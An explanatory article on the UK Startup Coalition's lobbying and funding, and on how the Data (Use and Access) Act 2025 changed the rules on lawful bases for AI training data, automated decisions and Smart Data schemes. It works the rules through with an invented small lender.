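# The Startup Coalition on UK data protection reform and data for training AI

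## The group, the two bills and the rules they changed

The Startup Coalition is a lobby group for technology startups in the United Kingdom. Until 2023 it was called Coadec, short for the Coalition for a Digital Economy. It campaigns on tax reliefs for investors, visas, competition law and the rules for using data. Two successive governments set out to rewrite the data rules after Brexit. The Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) fell in 2024. Labour's Data (Use and Access) Bill (Data Bill) became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Data Act). The Data Bill's passage through Parliament also involved a dispute about copyright and the training of AI models, another subject on which the group has lobbied.

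### From Coadec to the Startup Coalition

Mike Butcher, editor-at-large of the technology news site TechCrunch, and Jeff Lynn, co-founder of the online investment platform Seedrs, founded Coadec in 2010, according to *Tech Startup Manifesto 2022* (2022), which Coadec wrote with The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank for entrepreneurs. Lynn announced the group's new name, the Startup Coalition, in *Start-ups are at the heart of our growth story*, an article for the newspaper City AM. He recalled a time when startup founders were "a curious oddity" in a few pockets of East London and had nobody to argue for them when ministers made policy. He said the group changed its name because nearly every sector now used digital technology and startups had spread through the whole economy. According to FinTech Alliance's *Coadec rebrands as the Startup Coalition* (2023), Lynn and the executive director,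 Dom Hallas, revealed the name on 12 June 2023 at an event with Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister.

The group's figures for its own size have grown. In 2022 it counted over 2,000 startups in its network, and it gave the same figure in evidence to Parliament on a competition bill soon after it changed its name to the Startup Coalition. In an undated response to the Competition and Markets Authority, the competition regulator, it counted "over 2,500 startups and investors". By 2025, in evidence on the Data Bill, it claimed over 4,000 startups and investors in its "community". Because the later totals include investors, the rise from 2,000 to 4,000 does not show that the number of startups doubled.

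Belonging to the network also does not commit a firm to the group's positions. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, James Smith, chief executive of Human Native AI, told a committee of MPs that the group represented his company. The company aims to help AI companies license more of the material they train on. Such a startup has a commercial reason to want developers to pay for data that startups training models have a reason to want for free.

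It is harder to establish who funds the group, though several reports name Google. In September 2014 the business news site FinSMEs listed four sponsors: Google, the software company Intuit, the startup workspace provider TechHub and a firm called iHorizon. A news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *Government policy should be to support 'disruptive innovation', says tech start-up body*, also listed Google as a backer, along with venture capitalists, angel investors and developers. In early 2025 *Revealed*, by the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, reported that the group received funding from Google. It also reported support from Entrepreneur First, an investment firm whose chief operating officer, Tom Shinner, sat on the group's board. Matt Clifford, who co-founded the firm, wrote the AI plan that the government accepted in full in January 2025. The newsletter learned through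 a freedom of information request that Entrepreneur First held stakes in at least eight companies involved in the coalition.

None of these accounts gives an amount, so they show a link with Google but not how far the group depends on it. The interests the group shares with Google do not show this either. In its response to the competition regulator's investigation of the cloud computing market, the group welcomed the scrutiny but opposed any limit on the discounts and free credits that cloud companies give to startups. That position benefits both Google, which sells cloud services, and the startups that buy them. Google would also gain from the copyright exception for AI training that the group seeks for small British developers.

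Labour ministers met the Startup Coalition about once a month on average to discuss AI regulation and copyright, according to Democracy for Sale. A spokesperson replied that an organisation advocating for startups would naturally see ministers and officials regularly. A second Democracy for Sale article, *Revealed*, on the technology industry's influence over Labour, counted 24 ministerial meetings between July and December 2024 for the Startup Coalition and the larger trade body techUK combined. Over the same six months, ministers held 90 meetings with executives of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

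### Personal data, controllers and lawful bases

Personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Loan applications and bank statements contain it, and so does a blog post about a named neighbour, even if anyone can read it. The main rules are in the UK GDPR, the version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept in its own law after Brexit. The Data Protection Act 2018 applies alongside it, and separate regulations on electronic communications cover matters such as cookies and marketing messages.

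Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A company that only stores or handles data on a controller's instructions is a processor and carries fewer duties. A firm of ten people that makes those decisions is as much a controller as a high-street bank, although the bank has a compliance department and the small firm's founder probably has to look up the rules online.

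A controller needs a lawful basis to use personal data, which must be one of the grounds in Article 6 of the UK GDPR. The best known is consent. Others cover uses that are necessary to perform a contract with the person, comply with a legal obligation, protect someone's life or carry out a public task. The sixth original ground, legitimate interests, allows a controller to use data without consent if the use is necessary and the person's interests do not outweigh it. The Data Act added recognised legitimate interests, a short statutory list of purposes, such as responding to emergencies or detecting crime, for which the controller does not have to weigh the person's interests against the use.

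A controller with a lawful basis must still tell people what it is doing with their data, respect limits on reusing it for new purposes and answer requests from people who want to see what it holds about them.

### From consultation to Act

The government's consultation, "Data: a new direction", ran from 10 September to 19 November 2021 and received 2,924 responses. In the UK government's *Data: a new direction* response (2022), ministers promised more certainty for firms using personal data in new technologies and less paperwork for everyone. They also said that almost any organisation complying with the existing rules would comply with the new ones. Respondents liked many of the proposals, but some objected to removing the right to human review of automated decisions, and others to dropping the legitimate interests balancing test for children's data.

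Many respondents also worried about adequacy, the European Commission's formal finding that another country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there from the EU without extra safeguards. Coadec shared the concern. Its 2022 manifesto with The Entrepreneurs Network asked the next prime minister to modernise data regulations while making sure that the EU agreement survived. The first aim makes the second harder, since each departure from the European rules gives the Commission something new to assess. For a startup with customers in both the UK and the EU, lighter British rules could easily cost more than they saved if every transfer from the EU needed its own legal paperwork.

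The government introduced the DPDI Bill in 2022 and a revised version in 2023. The bill had not passed when the prime minister called the 2024 election, so it lapsed with that Parliament. *Startup Coalition publishes manifesto*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, reports the group's call to "get smart data done" by reviving the bill's measures on Smart Data. Under Smart Data schemes, firms must pass a customer's data to an authorised third party when the customer asks them to.

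The new Labour government introduced the Data Bill in the House of Lords on 23 October 2024. Clifford Chance's *UK data reform resurrected* (2024) found that it kept more of the old bill than many commentators had expected. It retained the Smart Data framework, recognised legitimate interests, the looser rules on automated decisions and a plan to make the data protection regulator take account of innovation and competition. Labour dropped several measures to cut compliance work and an attempt to narrow the definition of personal data, which Clifford Chance interpreted as mostly a way to protect adequacy. Losing the narrower definition mattered to anyone who hoped for deregulation, because information that falls outside the definition needs no lawful basis.

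The group still supported the bill. In its 2025 evidence, it urged Parliament to pass the text "as originally introduced", arguing almost entirely from the benefits of Smart Data. It did not mention lawful bases, automated decisions or copyright. By then the House of Lords had voted to add the Kidron amendments, a set of changes on copyright and transparency in AI training led by the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, so the group was in effect also asking for a bill without them.

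The Data Act received Royal Assent, the last step in making a statute, on 19 June 2025. Most of it has little to do with AI. The UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), an official summary, puts digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables beside Smart Data and the changes to data protection. Nor did the whole Act take effect at once. The UK government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025* plans for commencement set out four stages, and ministers then made regulations to bring each group of provisions into force. The dates that matter most here are these:

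| Provision | In force |
|---|---|
| Framework for Smart Data schemes (Part 1) | 20 August 2025 |
| Government's duty to report on copyright and AI | 20 August 2025 |
| Changes to lawful bases, including recognised legitimate interests | 5 February 2026 |
| New rules on automated decisions | 5 February 2026 |
| Controllers' duty to handle complaints from the public | 19 June 2026 |

Part 1 took effect in August 2025, but it did not oblige any energy supplier or pension provider to share data, because it gives ministers the power to set up Smart Data schemes by further regulations. The February changes bound firms directly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, confirmed in its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) that most of the remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the UK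 government's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026), the old safeguards still govern automated decisions that a firm took before that date.

### One web page, two bodies of law

The reporting duty in the table concerns copyright, which gives the people who create or own a work control over who may copy it. Data protection is a separate area of law that protects the people whom information is about.

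Suppose a local newspaper's website carries a profile of a baker. The newspaper owns the copyright in the article, which is full of the baker's personal data. A developer that scrapes the page, using software to download it automatically, both copies a work and collects personal data. Even with a licence from the newspaper, the developer needs a lawful basis for using the facts about the baker, and having that basis does not stop the newspaper from objecting to unlicensed copying. Some pages raise only one of these issues, such as a washing-machine manual, which is protected by copyright but probably names nobody. Enforcement also differs, since the ICO can investigate and fine a controller, whereas a copyright owner usually has to go to court.

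People who argue about AI training often consider only one of these laws. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) records a December 2025 hearing on AI and copyright, where Vinous Ali, the Startup Coalition's deputy executive director, told peers that copyright protects the expression of ideas in a fixed form "rather than the very facts themselves". That is right as a general statement about copyright. But data protection covers facts about living people, so a developer who won the copyright argument on that ground would still have to comply with data protection law when using those facts.

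At the same hearing, Viscount Colville of Culross, a member of the committee, said copyright lawyers had told peers that building a training database involves making copies. Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, another technology lobby, agreed and said this was why developers need a text and data mining (TDM) exception. A TDM exception lets people copy works for computer analysis without the copyright holder's permission. The exception would not provide a lawful basis under the UK GDPR.

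### An invented lender

These rules can all apply to one small business. Suppose an invented company with ten employees makes small loans to self-employed people. It trains a language model on text from public websites, including trade forums, local news and small firms' own pages, to interpret what applicants write about their work. With each applicant's agreement, it also uses a year of transactions from the applicant's bank. Software then scores the application and, if the score is low enough, refuses the loan without any employee looking at the case.

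The lender decides why and how to use all this data, so it is the controller, both for the applicants and for the strangers whose names turn up in the web text. It faces four legal questions:

1. **Lawful basis.** Which ground in Article 6 allows it to train on personal data from the web, and which allows it to use the applicants' data?
2. **Automated decision.** What does it owe an applicant whom the software has refused without any human involvement?
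3. **Access to bank data.** Can it insist that a bank hand over the transactions when the applicant wants to share them, and on what conditions?
4. **Copyright.** Did it need permission from the owners of the web pages before it copied them to train the model?

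## Legitimate interests and automated decisions

### Training on other people's words

The invented lender has never dealt with most of the people who appear in its web text. Suppose one of them is a plasterer who once complained about a client on a trade forum. The lender has no contract with the plasterer, no practical way to ask for consent and no legal duty to build a language model, which leaves legitimate interests as its lawful basis. In *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, the ICO came to the same view about scraped text in general, although creative businesses had proposed consent and other respondents had suggested public task, the basis for official functions.

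A controller has to pass all three parts of the legitimate interests test. It must have a legitimate purpose, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests of the person the data is about must not override its own.

In January 2024 the ICO applied the first two parts to AI training fairly generously. It accepted that a developer's interest could be commercial gain if the developer could show what the model was for, according to ITPro's *Generative AI training in the crosshairs as ICO set to examine legality*. It also accepted that most generative AI training depended on large-scale scraping. The law firm Cooley called this position "seemingly highly permissive". The ICO tightened it after a consultation in which respondents said that developers could collect data in other ways, as the technology lawyers' society SCL reported in *ICO responds to consultation series on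 generative AI* (2024). Under the stricter view, as summarised by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, a developer must show that it needs to scrape and must have a "specific and clear interest", for which general commercial or societal benefits are unlikely to be enough.

The lender has a good case on the purpose test, because it wants a model that understands how self-employed people describe their work, which is a much narrower aim than building a general chatbot. Necessity is harder to show, because the lender could license text from a trade publisher or start from a model that somebody else has already trained. If it needs the vocabulary of plastering, it should remove plasterers' names before training, since they add nothing.

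In the balancing test, the plasterer's expectations weigh against the lender, because he or she was writing for other plasterers and would hardly expect a lender to read the post. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy briefing* (2025) on the Data Bill points out, about AI training, that people cannot object to a use of their data they don't know about. In the lender's favour, it is not deciding anything about the plasterer, and the harm is small unless the model repeats the personal details. A lender could probably pass if it filtered its text and published a clear notice, but probably not if it scraped everything and told nobody.

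Filtering also matters because posts can contain special category data, a class of sensitive information that includes health data and ethnic origin. If the plasterer's post mentions a back injury, a controller needs both a lawful basis and a condition under Article 9 of the UK GDPR to use that information. Civil society groups told the ICO that it was difficult to see how developers of generative AI could ever meet an Article 9 condition.

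The Ada Lovelace Institute also worried that developers would present training as scientific research. The Data Bill's definition of research included technological development that someone could "reasonably" describe as scientific, and the bill let researchers use people's data in a new way without telling them if doing so would take disproportionate effort. Ministers replied that they were only writing existing guidance notes into the law and did not mean to cover product development. The institute objected that the bill did not exclude product development. The lender would struggle to present its model as scientific research, but a large AI laboratory that publishes papers would find it easier.

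### The list without a balancing test

A controller relying on a recognised legitimate interest does not have to weigh anybody's interests against its own, but the list of these interests covers only certain public purposes. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2025) described entries for national security, public security and defence, emergencies, and crime. The Act also lists safeguarding vulnerable people and some disclosures to bodies with public tasks. The lender could probably use the crime entry to check applications for fraud, but training AI is not on the list, so it would still need the ordinary three-part test for its web text.

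The Conservative government argued that the list would provide legal certainty. According to Big Brother Watch, companies had said in consultation that they feared the legal consequences of getting the balance wrong. That fear is reasonable for a firm with no lawyer, but the list relieves it only for the purposes it names. A startup that trains models on web text is as uncertain as before.

Ministers can add to the list by regulations that Parliament must approve. They must consider people's rights, and the addition must protect a public objective such as public health or an important economic interest. Big Brother Watch warned that a future minister could add "workplace productivity" on economic grounds, which could allow intrusive monitoring of staff. It noted that MPs last voted down regulations of this type in 1978. A minister could use the same economic argument to try to add AI training.

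Labour had doubts about this power while in opposition. In a 2024 debate on the DPDI Bill, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch told the Lords there was "no strong reason for needing that extra power". She then led the Data Bill through the Lords for the Labour government with the power still in it. Big Brother Watch said the government had given no new reason for the power.

### Old Article 22 and its replacement

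The lender's refusals raise the separate issue of automated decisions. Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR barred solely automated decisions that had a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The ICO's guidance, *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, lists three exceptions. A controller could automate the decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorised it, or if the person explicitly consented.

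Lawyers found it hard to tell which decisions this rule covers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked in *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021) how much human input takes a decision outside the rule, and whether the decision happens when software produces a score or when somebody uses it. The article also reported that a government taskforce wanted to remove Article 22 from UK law.

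Neither government went that far. The Data Act instead reversed the default, so a controller may now automate most significant decisions if it provides certain safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The stricter approach still applies to special category data, where the person must explicitly consent, or the decision must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required by law.

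| | Old Article 22 | Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decision with no human involvement | Barred, with three exceptions | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Special category data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Much the same |
| The lender's automatic refusal | Needs an exception, probably explicit consent | Needs a lawful basis and working safeguards |

Under the old rule, the lender might have argued that automation was necessary for the loan contract. That argument would have been risky, because an employee could read the applications, though more slowly. Explicit consent would have been safer, but the applicants had agreed only to the use of their bank transactions. The lender would have needed separate consent to let software decide, and another way of assessing anyone who refused.

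The lender can now refuse applicants first and deal with complaints afterwards. It still needs someone with the authority to overturn the software's decisions, and in a firm of ten that may well be the founder. The lender saves money mainly on applicants who never challenge a refusal.

A year of an applicant's bank transactions may show payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union, and so reveal health, religion or union membership. If the software relies on those payments, the stricter rule applies again, and the lender must ask for explicit consent, involve a person in the decision or keep the payments out of the score. The Act also forbids solely automated significant decisions that rely on a recognised legitimate interest. So the lender could use the crime entry to flag a suspicious application, but its software could not rely on that entry to reject the application for fraud without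 a meaningful human check.

### What the group has said

In 2014, Coadec and techUK commissioned a law firm to work out how the EU's draft data protection rules would affect "Lend.io", an imaginary financial startup. In *Personal data matters, particularly to the startups we love*, a summary written jointly with Coadec, techUK's Antony Walker said that the draft might entirely prohibit automated profiling with legal effects. Lend.io would then have to pay people to review its lending decisions, "massively increasing their costs". He also said that changes to the definition of legitimate interest could overwhelm consumers with confusing requests for consent.

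Paperwork would add other costs. A startup with data on more than 5,000 people would have to appoint a data protection officer, and one doing more advanced processing would need the ICO's permission before operating. The article did not estimate these costs. It said that startups "gain hugely" from rules that give consumers confidence, and that the ICO already lacked the resources for its work. Coadec asked for more money for the regulator in its *Startup Manifesto* the same year, according to Manchester Digital.

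The total ban never came, because the final EU regulation contained the three exceptions that the UK later inherited. Lend.io could have kept its automated lending by obtaining explicit consent. The study's forecast was too gloomy on this point, but it was fair enough as lobbying on a draft that could still change.

By 2019 the group was defending the EU rules against a stricter British addition. The ICO had drafted a code on the design of online services that children were likely to use. In its response to the consultation on the *Age Appropriate Design code* (2019), Coadec objected that the draft covered almost any website and would force startups to check every user's age. They would have to collect more data about all their users in order to collect less about children. Coadec also warned that the companies best placed to sell age checks were "adult entertainment giants", and that fragmented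 regulation could help large incumbents.

The Startup Coalition called algorithmic curation and profiling among the most critical threats to children's wellbeing, and asked for clearer technical guidance. More broadly, it complained that the ICO had changed the requirements a year after startups had paid to comply with the GDPR, and would take the UK out of step with Europe. That argument counts against any large change to the rules, including one meant to help business, because firms have to pay to learn the new rules.

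In 2022 Coadec again wanted reform, within limits. Its manifesto with The Entrepreneurs Network called data regulations "cumbersome" and said that firms were deleting valuable data instead of using it well. It also cited research that the GDPR had caused a third of apps to leave Google's Play store and halved the number of new ones. If that is right, the GDPR as a whole did serious harm, but the figures do not show how much of it came from Article 22 or the legitimate interests test. The manifesto proposed no change to either. Another Coadec report that year (de Coverley Veale, Hallas and Friedlander, 2022) found that startups had deep reservations about every key proposal they were polled on in the EU's draft AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR.

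The Startup Coalition has made no known statement on the legitimate interests or automated decision clauses of the DPDI Bill or the Data Bill. It also has no known response to "Data: a new direction", to the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, or to the ICO's consultation on generative AI, though it may have sent comments that were not published. Its 2025 evidence backed the Data Bill as a whole, so it supported these clauses only as part of the bill.

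techUK was much more active. It published *Evolving the UK’s approach to data protection* (2021) in response to the government's consultation, and the ICO thanked it for bringing the technology sector together to discuss generative AI. The joint study of 2014 does not make techUK's later views the group's own.

### The case for looser rules

techUK's main argument was that the old law held back useful automation. Its techUK briefing on the Data Bill gave the example of Intuit, which automatically matches customers with suitable tax specialists or bookkeepers. It also described how the US Department of Veterans Affairs sorts and digitises paper letters, and so cut turnaround time by 90%. These are odd examples. Choosing a bookkeeper for a customer is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect, and sorting a letter is barely a decision about anybody, so Article 22 would probably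 have allowed both. The invented lender is a better example, because the old rule really did restrict it. The briefing also recognised that AI carries risks.

Chris Combemale, chief executive of the Data & Marketing Association, said the DPDI Bill would create an "innovative and flexible" regime, in ITPro's *DMA calls on UK parliament to push through data reform bill*. The Conservative government estimated that its revised bill as a whole would bring gains of £4.7 billion by 2033, according to Computer Weekly's *UK presses on with post-Brexit data protection reform*. Other businesses were still asking ministers not to diverge from the EU. Legal experts in ITPro's *UK’s new data protection bill “more cosmetic than substantive”, experts warn* expected little tangible benefit for many British firms.

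The compliance argument is strongest for very small firms, because a small lender can't spread the cost of a lawyer over millions of customers as a bank can. But lighter rules are only one remedy. Norval, Janssen and colleagues (2021) discussed startups' misconceptions about the law in *Data protection and tech startups* and concluded that such firms needed more support from regulators and more scrutiny. A founder who misunderstands the present rules may also misunderstand simpler ones. According to Open Rights Group's *PCAG ORG consultation roundtable*, participants at a discussion held by the digital rights campaigners and a privacy advisory group said the evidence of regulatory burden was "less clear cut" than the evidence of harm.

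### Who has to act

Most objections to the new rules on automated decisions concern the feature that saves the lender money. Marcus, Chaggar and colleagues (2025) argued in *Data Use and Access Bill*, a joint letter to the committee of MPs examining the bill, that the bill moved the work of preventing unfair decisions from companies to the people affected. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Big Brother Watch, Open Rights Group and the Bishop of Oxford. They said that under the old ban a firm had to think about its legal grounds before it switched the system on, whereas under the new rules its failures might show only once it was turning people down.

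The right to contest a decision is also of little use to somebody who cannot tell what went wrong. The bill required "information about" a decision, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a personalised explanation. That might require the lender to tell an applicant which parts of their bank data counted against them, or what change would have led to a loan. This seems a modest demand, because a lender that cannot explain a refusal will have trouble reviewing it properly.

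Human review also has weaknesses. Marcus and colleagues said that reviewers can lack the technical skill or authority to influence an outcome, and that the bill did not define sufficient authority or competence. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited a study in which people were 7% more likely to support automated decisions if a human was involved. A footnote in the same briefing adds that human involvement generally made the decisions less accurate. A reviewer might therefore make the lender's refusals more acceptable without making them more accurate.

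The letter also cited the Italian data protection authority's action against Deliveroo, over software that managed more than 8,000 riders, and a Dutch court's ruling against Uber and Ola in a case brought by British claimants. The signatories warned that British gig workers could lose such protection. They were partly right. A platform no longer has to fit most automated decisions into one of the old exceptions, but workers can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The signatories also noted that a firm could use somebody's postcode or regional accent with only the basic safeguards, since neither is special category data.

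Campaigners made similar points to the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. Tom Quinn reported on an open letter to Kyle from a coalition that included Amnesty International UK and trade unions. In *Joint letter*, the children's rights organisation 5Rights said that children would also face life-changing decisions made entirely by machines.

Ministers did not accept that the safeguards were too weak, and they took a power to define "meaningful" human involvement by regulations. Their reason, according to a government factsheet quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, was that technology and public expectations keep changing. The institute feared that a government could use this power to lift the restrictions wherever human review was inconvenient, and wanted the ICO to define the term in guidance instead. Ministers are right that Parliament cannot foresee every system, but startups that want certainty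 also have reason to dislike a definition that a minister can change.

Finally, the objectors warned that the changes could lead the UK to lose its adequacy finding from the EU. Burges Salmon's *UK data adequacy* noted that the Data Act introduced some divergence from EU law, but in July 2025 the European Commission proposed to renew its finding. Open Rights Group (2025) replied that the Commission had underestimated both the immediate effect of the changes and the scope for further divergence. The Commission still renewed the finding in December 2025, extending it until December 2031. For now, the lender can receive data from EU partners on the same terms as before.

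## Smart Data: access to customers' data at their request

The most useful data for the invented lender is the year of transactions in each applicant's bank account. The bank competes with the lender to make loans, so it has little reason to share those records. A Smart Data scheme obliges the bank, as the data holder, to pass them on when the customer asks.

The UK GDPR already gives people a right to data portability, which lets them move certain data between companies. According to the Open Data Institute (ODI), which promotes data sharing, the right achieved little at first because nobody had built the systems to make it work. Under Midata, a voluntary scheme, customers could download their records as spreadsheet files, but few people wanted to interpret a file and upload it to another company's website. Open Banking did better because firms' software exchanged the data directly.

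### How the lender gets the bank data

Open Banking, the UK's first Smart Data scheme, uses application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one company's software can request data from another's. A loan application goes roughly like this:

1. The applicant chooses to share bank data and sees what the request covers.
2. A firm authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, sends the request to the bank. The lender can seek authorisation itself or pay a firm that already has it.
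3. The applicant logs in with the bank and approves the request, so the lender never sees the password.
4. The bank sends the transactions through its API. It can refuse if it suspects fraud, but not because the lender is a competitor.
5. The applicant can later end the access. That stops new data from flowing, but does not by itself delete what the lender already has.

So if the applicant agrees, the lender can insist on getting their current account transactions, but not yet their pension or energy records.

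### What Part 1 leaves to ministers

Part 1 of the Data Act lets ministers extend this model to almost any sector. Ministers' regulations can also let customers get the data directly and let the third party act for them. The UK government's explanatory notes give the examples of making a payment and negotiating a better deal. Companies count as customers too. A separate power covers business data, such as prices, which a firm can release without customers' permission.

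The Act leaves most of the practical choices to those regulations. Ministers have to decide which data a scheme covers, who accredits the third parties, when a data holder may refuse a request and how large the fines are. They must consider the effects on customers, data holders, small businesses, innovation and competition. They must also consult before making the first rules for a type of data, and Parliament must approve those rules. The regulations cannot authorise any use of personal data that would break data protection law.

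### The group's case

In its 2025 evidence, the Startup Coalition strongly supported these powers. It argued that Smart Data "decouples services from data". A new firm could then compete on the quality of its service, and customers could switch without losing their records. The group expected the extra competition to bring better prices and quality.

The group wanted three new schemes. Open Finance would cover savings, investments, pensions and mortgages. Open Energy would let households share smart meter data to cut their bills, and Open Property would digitise house-buying. The group said that without the bill, access to data outside banking would probably stay "patchy or voluntary".

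Midata's failure supports that last point. The DRCF, a forum of UK digital regulators, also found that compulsory models, such as those in Australia and Brazil, give firms legal certainty and can drive rapid development.

The argument about competition is weaker. In Ctrl-Shift's *Data Mobility* (2018), a study for the government, economists from London Economics warned that easier switching can strengthen a dominant firm if customers switch to it. They thought this was a particular risk in markets that rely heavily on data, including financial services. They also expected little benefit from simply encouraging people to switch, because many don't recognise what they would gain. The hypothetical lender has a better case than most, because it can't assess an applicant without the bank's data.

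The group had made more detailed proposals in a February 2025 report with the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister. *New report calls on UK Government to unlock £27bn Smart Data ‘revolution’* (Duncan, 2025) lists what they wanted from each department. The Treasury would consult on Open Finance, and the energy department would consult on the design of a household scheme before Parliament's 2025 summer recess. The housing and technology departments would call for evidence on Open Property. The technology department would also examine whether the new Regulatory Innovation Office could oversee schemes across sectors. In its own account of the report, the Tony Blair Institute also proposed a single hub where people could give, review and withdraw consent.

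The institute argued that Open Banking had caused a boom in financial technology (fintech) investment, which it called "the direct result" of government action. Energy startups raised more money than fintech firms before the government announced Open Banking in 2014, but fintech investment then rose sharply while other sectors stayed flat. The timing is consistent with the institute's claim, but Open Banking did not launch until 2018, so early investors could at most have been anticipating it, and fintech also attracted investors for other reasons in those years.

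### Where the £27 billion comes from

The Startup Coalition told Parliament that Smart Data was an opportunity worth over £27 billion, and cited the Ctrl-Shift study. London Economics had produced the figure, which it called illustrative, by scaling up an estimate for Open Banking:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open Banking's gain as a share of retail and business banking | £1.069 billion ÷ £37 billion | 2.9% |
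| Adjustment for how much other sectors depend on customer data | 2.9% × 0.47 | 1.36% |
| Share applied to the whole economy | 1.36% × £2.04 trillion | £27.8 billion |

The first number came from a study by the consultancy CEBR, which estimated how much lenders would cut the extra interest they charge for risk if they had better information. London Economics then assumed that other sectors would gain in proportion to their use of customer data. It measured that use by counting the types of data relationship people have with each sector, such as six for financial services and 23 for shops. This is a weak basis for a forecast because shops and schools have no obvious equivalent of a cheaper loan. But the figure leaves out new products and services, which the study forecast to be worth much more.

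Even if the method were sound, most of the £27 billion would come from sectors outside the group's three proposed schemes. Under the study's weights, shops account for about 44% of the total, or £12 billion. Finance, insurance, pensions and energy together account for about 13%, or £3.6 billion, and the property industry accounts for none of it.

Newer modelling is more useful to the group. The government's strategy, the Department for Business and Trade's *Smart Data 2035* (2026), estimates that a home-buying scheme would be worth £4.2 billion a year by 2043 and an energy scheme £2.1 billion. With retail and trade, the total reaches £9.6 billion a year. The models cover different sectors and dates, so this lower total does not disprove the older figure of £27 billion. The older figure has kept circulating, and FF News later attributed it to the Startup Coalition itself.

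The group gave two other figures without a source. One was that over 12 million consumers used Open Banking, while the Tony Blair Institute said 11 million. Either is plausible for early 2025, since the Department for Business and Trade counted 7.7 million users in August 2023 and over 17 million in January 2026. The department's total includes businesses, however, so "consumers" was slightly too narrow. The UK government's *Smart Data Challenge Prize* report has since put the number above 18 million.

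The other figure, a £4 billion startup sector, is harder to check. The group attributed the sector to Open Banking, while the institute described £4 billion as the value of the fintech sector that Open Banking powers. The figure cannot be the value of all British fintech, which attracted $3.6 billion of investment in 2025 alone. It may be a fair estimate for firms built on Open Banking, but neither organisation explained which firms it had counted or whether all of them existed because of the scheme.

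### Customers' data and training data

An applicant who shares bank transactions to get a loan has not agreed to their use in training an AI model. The group does not mention training in its evidence, and the benefits it describes go to customers who choose to share their data for a service.

Before it could train its scoring software on past applicants' transactions, the lender would need a lawful basis for the training as well as for the loan decision, and it would have to tell the applicants. They had agreed to share their data only for their own applications, so the safest course would be to ask for separate consent and not to treat people worse for refusing. Using payments that reveal someone's health or religion would probably require explicit consent.

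The rules of the scheme can be stricter still. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a firm that collects account information for a customer may use it only for the service the customer explicitly requested. For future schemes, Part 1 lets ministers regulate how third parties process the data and whether they pass it on.

Synthetic data, which imitates customers' records without copying any of them, avoids much of this difficulty. In the FCA's *Open finance TechSprints*, 17 firms used it to develop and test tools for mortgages and small-business finance between November 2025 and February 2026. It suits early testing, but the lender would still need real outcomes to learn whether its software predicts who repays.

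The strategy promises "AI-ready" data from Smart Data schemes and a guidebook for scheme designers by early 2027. That might make it easier for an AI service to read a customer's records, but it does not give developers permission to train on them.

### Costs and consent

The ODI expects large data holders to bear much of the short-term cost of building the new systems. It notes that banks' costs caused friction under Open Banking, particularly when the benefit to consumers was not yet clear. The ODI therefore proposes proving the value early, and it still wants compulsory schemes in finance, energy and property, the same three sectors the group chose.

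The group told Parliament that the bill would help consumers and competition "without adding cost to the public purse". It was right that firms would pay most of the costs. Part 1 bars the government from giving financial assistance to data holders, and it allows a levy on them or on the third parties that receive data. Ministers can also permit fees that exceed the cost of providing a service. But firms may pass these costs on to customers, and the strategy has since committed at least £36 million of public money over four years.

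Startups could also count as data holders. The hypothetical lender keeps loan records, so an Open Finance scheme might require it to build an API for its competitors. Ministers can set lighter rules for small firms, and the Startup Coalition's members have good reason to ask for them.

Ctrl-Shift warned that many people know little about how companies use their data, which leaves them open to abuse. It also said the lack of a robust liability model was a barrier to new services. If shared data leaks, the customer needs to know whether the bank or the third party must put things right.

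The Department for Business and Trade replied to such concerns in a letter about the strategy, promising "strong protections for privacy, security and consent at its core". Accreditation and the duty to obey data protection law should keep out many careless firms. They do less to protect someone who needs a loan when every lender asks for a year of transactions. An applicant who refuses may get no loan, and a hub for withdrawing consent would not change that.

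### From the Act to working schemes

The government published its strategy in March 2026, with targets of at least five active schemes by 2030 and at least 20 by 2035. The first target is easier than it looks because it includes Open Banking, which already exists, and a road fuel scheme that uses business data such as prices and needs no customer records. The 2035 target also includes voluntary schemes run by industry, which the group had said would leave access patchy.

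Progress on the February 2025 proposals has been slower than the group wanted:

| What the group and the institute wanted | Government plans and progress in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Treasury consultation on Open Finance | FCA discussion paper on a first scheme planned for late 2026, and work on long-term rules in 2027 |
| Consultation on an energy scheme before the 2025 summer recess | Consultation planned for 2026, with regulations in 2027 or 2028 |
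| Call for evidence on Open Property | Call for evidence planned, and an industry roadmap published in May |
| Examination of oversight across sectors | Consultation promised |
| New Smart Data roadmap | Strategy published in March |

The FCA timetable comes from Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes open finance roadmap* (2026). Jones (2026) reported in *First roadmap for Open Property launches to transform UK homebuying* that the government paid for the property roadmap. Open Banking is due to move to permanent rules under the Data Act. According to Open Banking Expo, the Chancellor committed to putting the regulations before Parliament by the end of 2026. Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services* describes a proposed right for authorised firms to set up variable recurring payments from a customer's account, which would let them move money as well as read data.

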